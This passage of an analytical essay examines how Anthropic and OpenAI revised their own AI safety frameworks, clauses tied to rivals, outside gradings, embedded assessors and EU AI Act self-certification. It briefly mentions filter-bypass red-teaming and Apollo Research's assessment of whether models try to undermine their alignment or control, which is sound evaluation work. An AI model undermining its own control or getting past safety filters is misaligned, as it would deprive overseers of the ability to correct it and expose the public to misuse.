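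Whoever estimates the number of groups can therefore greatly alter the safeguards without changing the public limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that, while estimates remain this poor, exceeding a risk threshold need not automatically block a release. It could instead require the company to run more tests or notify its regulator, which might be able to veto the release.

They also note that companies understand their models, while governments have intelligence about attackers. The government could therefore estimate how many groups might attack, the company could supply its test results, and each could challenge the other's evidence. A company that supplied both could meet almost any public limit by assuming that few people wanted to do harm.

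## Whether levels that companies set for themselves hold

A limit protects people only if it still holds when keeping it becomes expensive. A government usually has to consult people or pass a law to loosen a public limit, but a company can loosen its own at a board meeting. The company has the strongest reason to do so when a finished model turns out to be slightly over the limit.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest records, because both have published frameworks since 2023. Neither has announced releasing a model in breach of its own limits, but both have revised those limits, in several cases shortly before a model would have tested them.

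### Anthropic's revisions

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The main changes are listed below, with reasons taken mostly from the log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Where the models stood | Anthropic's reason |
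|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An early level of autonomy leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards; full tests every six months instead of three | All models still under the basic safeguards, ASL-2 | The old level of autonomy did not call for ASL-3, and frequent tests left less time for thorough ones |
| March 2025 | End of the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Under eight weeks before Claude Opus 4, the first model released under ASL-3 | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels |
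| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risk |
| February 2026 | End of the promise to pause regardless of rivals | Two weeks after Anthropic described the AI research threshold as increasingly hard to rule out | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
| April and July 2026 | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold | Four months from the July change to the finding that Anthropic had met it | The threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement |
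| May 2026 | New wording for the higher weapons threshold | Six months before the judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2 | The new wording tracks the threat better |

The May 2025 change is hard to judge from outside. Before it, the only thieves Anthropic's security did not have to stop were insiders working for highly sophisticated states. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to cause this than theft. That is plausible, but the change also meant that Anthropic never had to show that the security around Opus 4 met the older standard.

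The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It argued that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise because it expected that competition might make it harmful to keep, not because competition had forced it to break it. The argument is serious, but every other developer could use it too, and if they all did, none would pause first.

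The AI research threshold was the hardest to define. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

The July version settled a case that people had raised in discussion. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain per year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, because a ninefold gain is two triplings instead of one. But the threshold is not crossed, because the overall pace is the same as before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating.

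Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first to use the new wording, and the result was close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

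In November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the finding rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The distinction between current and future models could matter because several of Anthropic's remaining commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold. One requires an outside expert to review a heavily redacted Risk Report. If only future models count as highly capable, that requirement may not have taken effect.

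The new weapons threshold seems harder to reach than the old one. A model used to qualify if it could significantly help a team develop novel weapons. Now it qualifies only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that saved such a team months of work without replacing the specialist could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one.

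Even an honest company would make many of its revisions late, because it discovers what is wrong with a threshold when a model comes near it. Timing alone therefore doesn't prove bad faith. The direction of the changes is more informative, since revisions made when a model was close to a threshold or a security standard mostly weakened Anthropic's obligations. The duties it added in 2026 mostly require it to explain its decisions, through Risk Reports and outside review. Anthropic now tells readers more about the risk it accepts, but it has fewer commitments that could stop it from accepting that risk.

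### OpenAI's revisions

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. It would release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or lower. This was a limit on residual risk, although OpenAI stated it in words rather than numbers. OpenAI also assigned its Preparedness team to report regularly on the evidence and recommend changes. OpenAI disputes the team's reported disbanding in July 2026.

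OpenAI dropped the limit in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The new grades describe what a model can do, and the test for the remaining risk is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. The old and new rules might often give the same answer, since a very capable model with excellent safeguards could have earned a medium grade under the old rule. But the new rule is harder for a critic to check because "sufficiently" has no published definition, as the old grade did.

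The rewrite came as OpenAI's models approached the High level in biology. In February 2025 the company had warned that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in that field. OpenAI said the rewrite focused more sharply on the most important risks and gave its staff clearer guidance.

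OpenAI also removed persuasion from the areas it tracked. Fortune reported that OpenAI planned to use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and to monitor for violations. Those terms can restrain customers, but they don't stop OpenAI from releasing a more persuasive model.

### Clauses about rivals

Both companies have reserved the right to relax their requirements if other developers do less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

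These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards quietly, but they still let it weaken them a lot. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If the rival had a similar clause, it could then cite OpenAI's reduction to justify its own.

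Anthropic's first policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk. Since February 2026, the conditions have worked the other way round, and Anthropic promises to delay only if certain things are true of its rivals:

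- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
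- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is also when pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic could still pause, and has written that it would strongly consider doing so. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

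Google DeepMind has likewise warned that its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

California's law does little to prevent such changes. The state can punish a large developer for violating its published framework, but the developer can loosen that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Costs that companies have accepted

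There is also evidence that companies follow their own safety frameworks even when doing so slows them down or loses them customers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to its strongest cyber abilities.

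Public goals seem to work too. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October. A goal like this gives staff a deadline, but meeting it didn't require Anthropic to hold back a product.

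In the example where a company gave up the most, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay on 30 November 2026. It was at least six weeks long, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic needed better alignment and better security for the model's weights. The delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

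Anthropic also paused some model launches. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when its managers had an obvious reason to avoid bad news.

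This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed for safety, but weaker evidence that a written level holds, because Anthropic raised its standard at its own discretion. The passage about the delay doesn't specify a measurable standard that the next model must meet, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether training resumed because the security was good enough or because six weeks had passed.

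Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want the job. He also thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term. Recruitment pressure probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, because a company would have to lose a great many candidates to outweigh the revenue from a leading model.

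Anthropic doesn't expect voluntary promises to be enough. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

### Independent gradings

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic highest. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative limit on risk or specified the capability at which they would pause development.

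The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on their frameworks and on broader matters such as present harms and information sharing. A panel of experts reviews the evidence and awards letter grades. In July 2025 Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. By December OpenAI had risen to a C+, while Anthropic's grade was unchanged.

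These results depend largely on the grader's choice of criteria. SaferAI rewards numeric limits, so a company that thinks risk estimates are still too poor for such limits will lose marks for a defensible view. Both graders also work mainly from what companies publish or choose to disclose. Grades can quickly go out of date, as happened when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after both graders had assessed it.

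### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders began to see more in late 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions.

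METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for how it supports the conclusions.

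OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | Company | Scope and length |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people |
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control |
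| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI | Six weeks, on the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | OpenAI | Separate assessments, each within an agreed scope |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for both the company and the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work an essential part of the deal. Apollo soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

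The arrangement is a test of a voluntary promise. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the pledge. OpenAI instead presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a weaker commitment that companies had signed. The pilot may lead to fuller access later, but within about nine weeks of the pledge OpenAI was offering less than Altman had promised.

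The assessors cannot block a release, and each company's own leaders still make that decision. Anthropic's formal review process gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model. An assessor can make a bad decision embarrassing, which may be enough to prevent it, but a company under heavy commercial pressure could accept the embarrassment.

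### High-risk systems that providers certify themselves

The makers of ordinary high-risk systems face less outside scrutiny before sale. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks that a system meets the requirements:

- For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit and education, the provider checks its own system.
- For biometric systems, the provider may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.
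- For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, the existing procedure for the product applies. If a notified body has to assess the device, it checks the AI requirements too.

The maker of the screening tool would therefore examine its own quality management system and technical documentation, sign a declaration that the tool complies, and register it in an EU database. The maker must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to an authority that makes a reasoned request. The documentation must describe the risk management system, so an official could ask for the risk acceptability criteria.

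Few people outside the company would see its criteria for acceptable risk. The employer receives instructions that cover the hiring tool's accuracy and known risks, but not the limit the company set for itself. The public database describes the tool's purpose and leaves out the criteria. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the tool's role in the employer's decision, but not to the company's documents.

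Suppose that in 2027 a company limits its hiring tool's wrongful rejections to 2.5% of qualified applicants. A year later it measures 4%, and its managers raise the limit to 5%. The company has to repeat its assessment only if the tool's design or purpose has changed substantially, and even then it does the assessment itself. Either way, it doesn't have to announce the new limit, so critics couldn't trace the change as they can trace Anthropic's revisions, which Anthropic publishes.

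*Market surveillance authorities*, the national bodies that police products on sale, could intervene afterwards. They can demand documents, training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. If they find that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, they can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the provider does nothing, they can ban the system from their national market. If another country or the Commission objects to the measure, the Commission decides whether it was justified. Providers that break their obligations face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

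These powers are stronger than any assessor's at Anthropic or OpenAI, but an authority needs a reason to investigate. Anyone can complain to it, and providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But wrongly rejected applicants seldom know they have grounds to complain, and a provider may not regard a 4% error rate as an incident. Equality bodies could help, because the Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request documentation and, if that isn't enough, ask for a test of the system.

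An official who did open the file would have no legal limit to cite, so the old version of the criteria might be the most useful part, if the company had kept it. The official could ask why an error rate that the company considered unacceptable in 2027 became acceptable once its tool could no longer meet the old limit.
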